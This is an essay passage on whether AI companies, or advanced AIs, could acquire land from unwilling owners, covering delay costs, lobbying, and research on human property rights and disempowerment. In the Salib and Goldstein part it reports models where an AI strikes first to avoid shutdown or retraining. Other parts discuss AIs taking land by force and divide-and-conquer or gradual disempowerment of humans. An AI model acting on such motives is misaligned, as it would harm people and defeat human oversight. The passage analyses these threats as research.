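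Today's AI companies are rich but in a hurry. A $10 billion campus expected to earn 10 per cent a year loses $1 billion if it opens a year late, which is ten times what the land would cost even at $100,000 an acre. Chang notes that investors are also watching for returns. Such a company would pay a holdout very well to avoid a delay, but only if moving to another site would take just as long. Owners may therefore have the best chance of a high price if they refuse after the company has its permits and power.

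### Buying, changing the law and using force

A buyer can also try to change the laws that let people refuse. In the disputes over data centres, companies have mostly used existing law, by suing townships or relying on utilities' power to take land. A richer buyer could seek new laws, such as one that stopped counties from banning data centres or let AI companies force farmers to sell. Such a law would override thousands of refusals at once.

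Political campaigns cost little compared with data centres. California Forever spent $9 million on its ballot measure in Solano County, and one-thousandth of the four companies' capital spending for 2026 would pay for 80 such campaigns. But the measure was heading for defeat when the company withdrew it. After *Kelo*, public anger led most states to restrict takings. These cases show that voters can resist wealthy interests, but they involved far less money than a buyer rich from AI might have.

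The evidence on land assembly comes from places where an owner could go to court if someone occupied the land without buying it, so it doesn't show whether a very powerful actor would stay within the law. If AI systems could take land by force, they would not need to divide the owners or outbid anyone, but whether they would take it that way is a matter of argument.

### Whether people would still own anything

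Guive Assadi compares human owners to Alaskans. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion, but each state would then wonder whether it was next. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi on a podcast, objected that AIs could safely take only from those who no longer do useful work. Assadi replied that newer AIs will eventually make the present ones obsolete, so any AI that expects this has a reason to protect owners who no longer work (AXRP). The reply is weaker if AIs can keep upgrading themselves, which Filan thought might be easier for them than for people.

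Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI suddenly outgrows everybody else, because there would be no other powerful owners to alarm. He thinks there is a 5 to 10 per cent chance of the rapid self-improvement that could produce such an AI. The argument would also fail if AIs became so good at coordinating that they no longer needed property rights. Millions of copies of one model might coordinate almost that well.

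*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) relies more on trade. It models humans and advanced AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma. The law treats an AI as its company's property, so the company can shut it down or retrain it if its goals are wrong. This gives the AI a reason to strike first. A promise of peace isn't credible, because the victim of a breach might not survive to sue. But if AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could make many small deals. Each side would then expect to gain more from further deals than from destroying the other.

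This requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour may stay useful through comparative advantage, even if AIs are better at everything. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and could instead inspect ten buildings an hour, while a person could inspect one. Each inspection costs the AI $100 in lost earnings, so it gains by hiring a person for anything less. But if another copy of the AI costs $5 an hour to run, that copy can inspect a building for 50 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that.

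Land can't be copied as cheaply as AI labor, so landowners could gain bargaining power while workers lose it. But a landowner with no wage or other income may have to sell to live. Raudabaugh could turn the developers down partly because his farm already supported him.

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, look at whether people would resist together. In their model, a movement against replacing humans with AI fights a series of battles with an opposing movement. Let m be the number of parts the human movement is split into, n the number on the other side, and s how much stronger the other side is in total. The human movement wins with probability:

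q = (1 − (sm/n)ᵐ) / (1 − (sm/n)ᵐ⁺ⁿ)

If the other side is four times as strong and has two parts, a human movement wins 14 per cent of the time when united and less than 2 per cent when split into four. Complete unity is always best against a strong enough opponent.

People may still prefer to wait and see, because joining means giving something up now. In this example, unity raises the chance of winning by about 13 percentage points, so joining is worthwhile only if victory is worth about eight times what they give up. Park and Tegmark predict that people are less likely to join if they care little about the future, underestimate the harm, expect to benefit from the other side's victory, or think the result is already certain. Their evidence is historical examples and statements by AI executives, which illustrate the model more than they test it.

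The model also doesn't include prices. Park and Tegmark's "collaborationists" are people who think they will gain if the other side wins, and some farmers who sell to data-centre companies do gain. An AI-rich buyer wouldn't need to mislead such people about their interests, because it could pay them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without open conflict. Governments and companies respond to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need shrinks, and each step may look sensible to those who take it. This threatens an owner's ability to refuse a sale even if nobody abolishes property rights, because her refusal depends on courts and councils that have a reason to protect her. Loudoun County is a mild example of a government that has come to depend on someone other than its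 residents, as its leaders defend data centres for the revenue they bring.

Some people who expect human labour to lose its value compare the future to the enclosure of English common land. They argue that once AIs no longer need workers, the AIs will want only people's land and other resources. Between the 17th and early 20th centuries, Parliament passed more than 5,000 acts that turned open fields and commons into private plots. It generally wanted the consent of people who owned most of the land, often three-quarters or more by value, so a few large owners could outweigh many small ones. Many cottagers had grazed a cow on the common by custom, without legal title, so they could not hold out by refusing to sell. Enclosure is therefore a better guide to how land can be taken by changing the law than to how it can be bought from reluctant owners.
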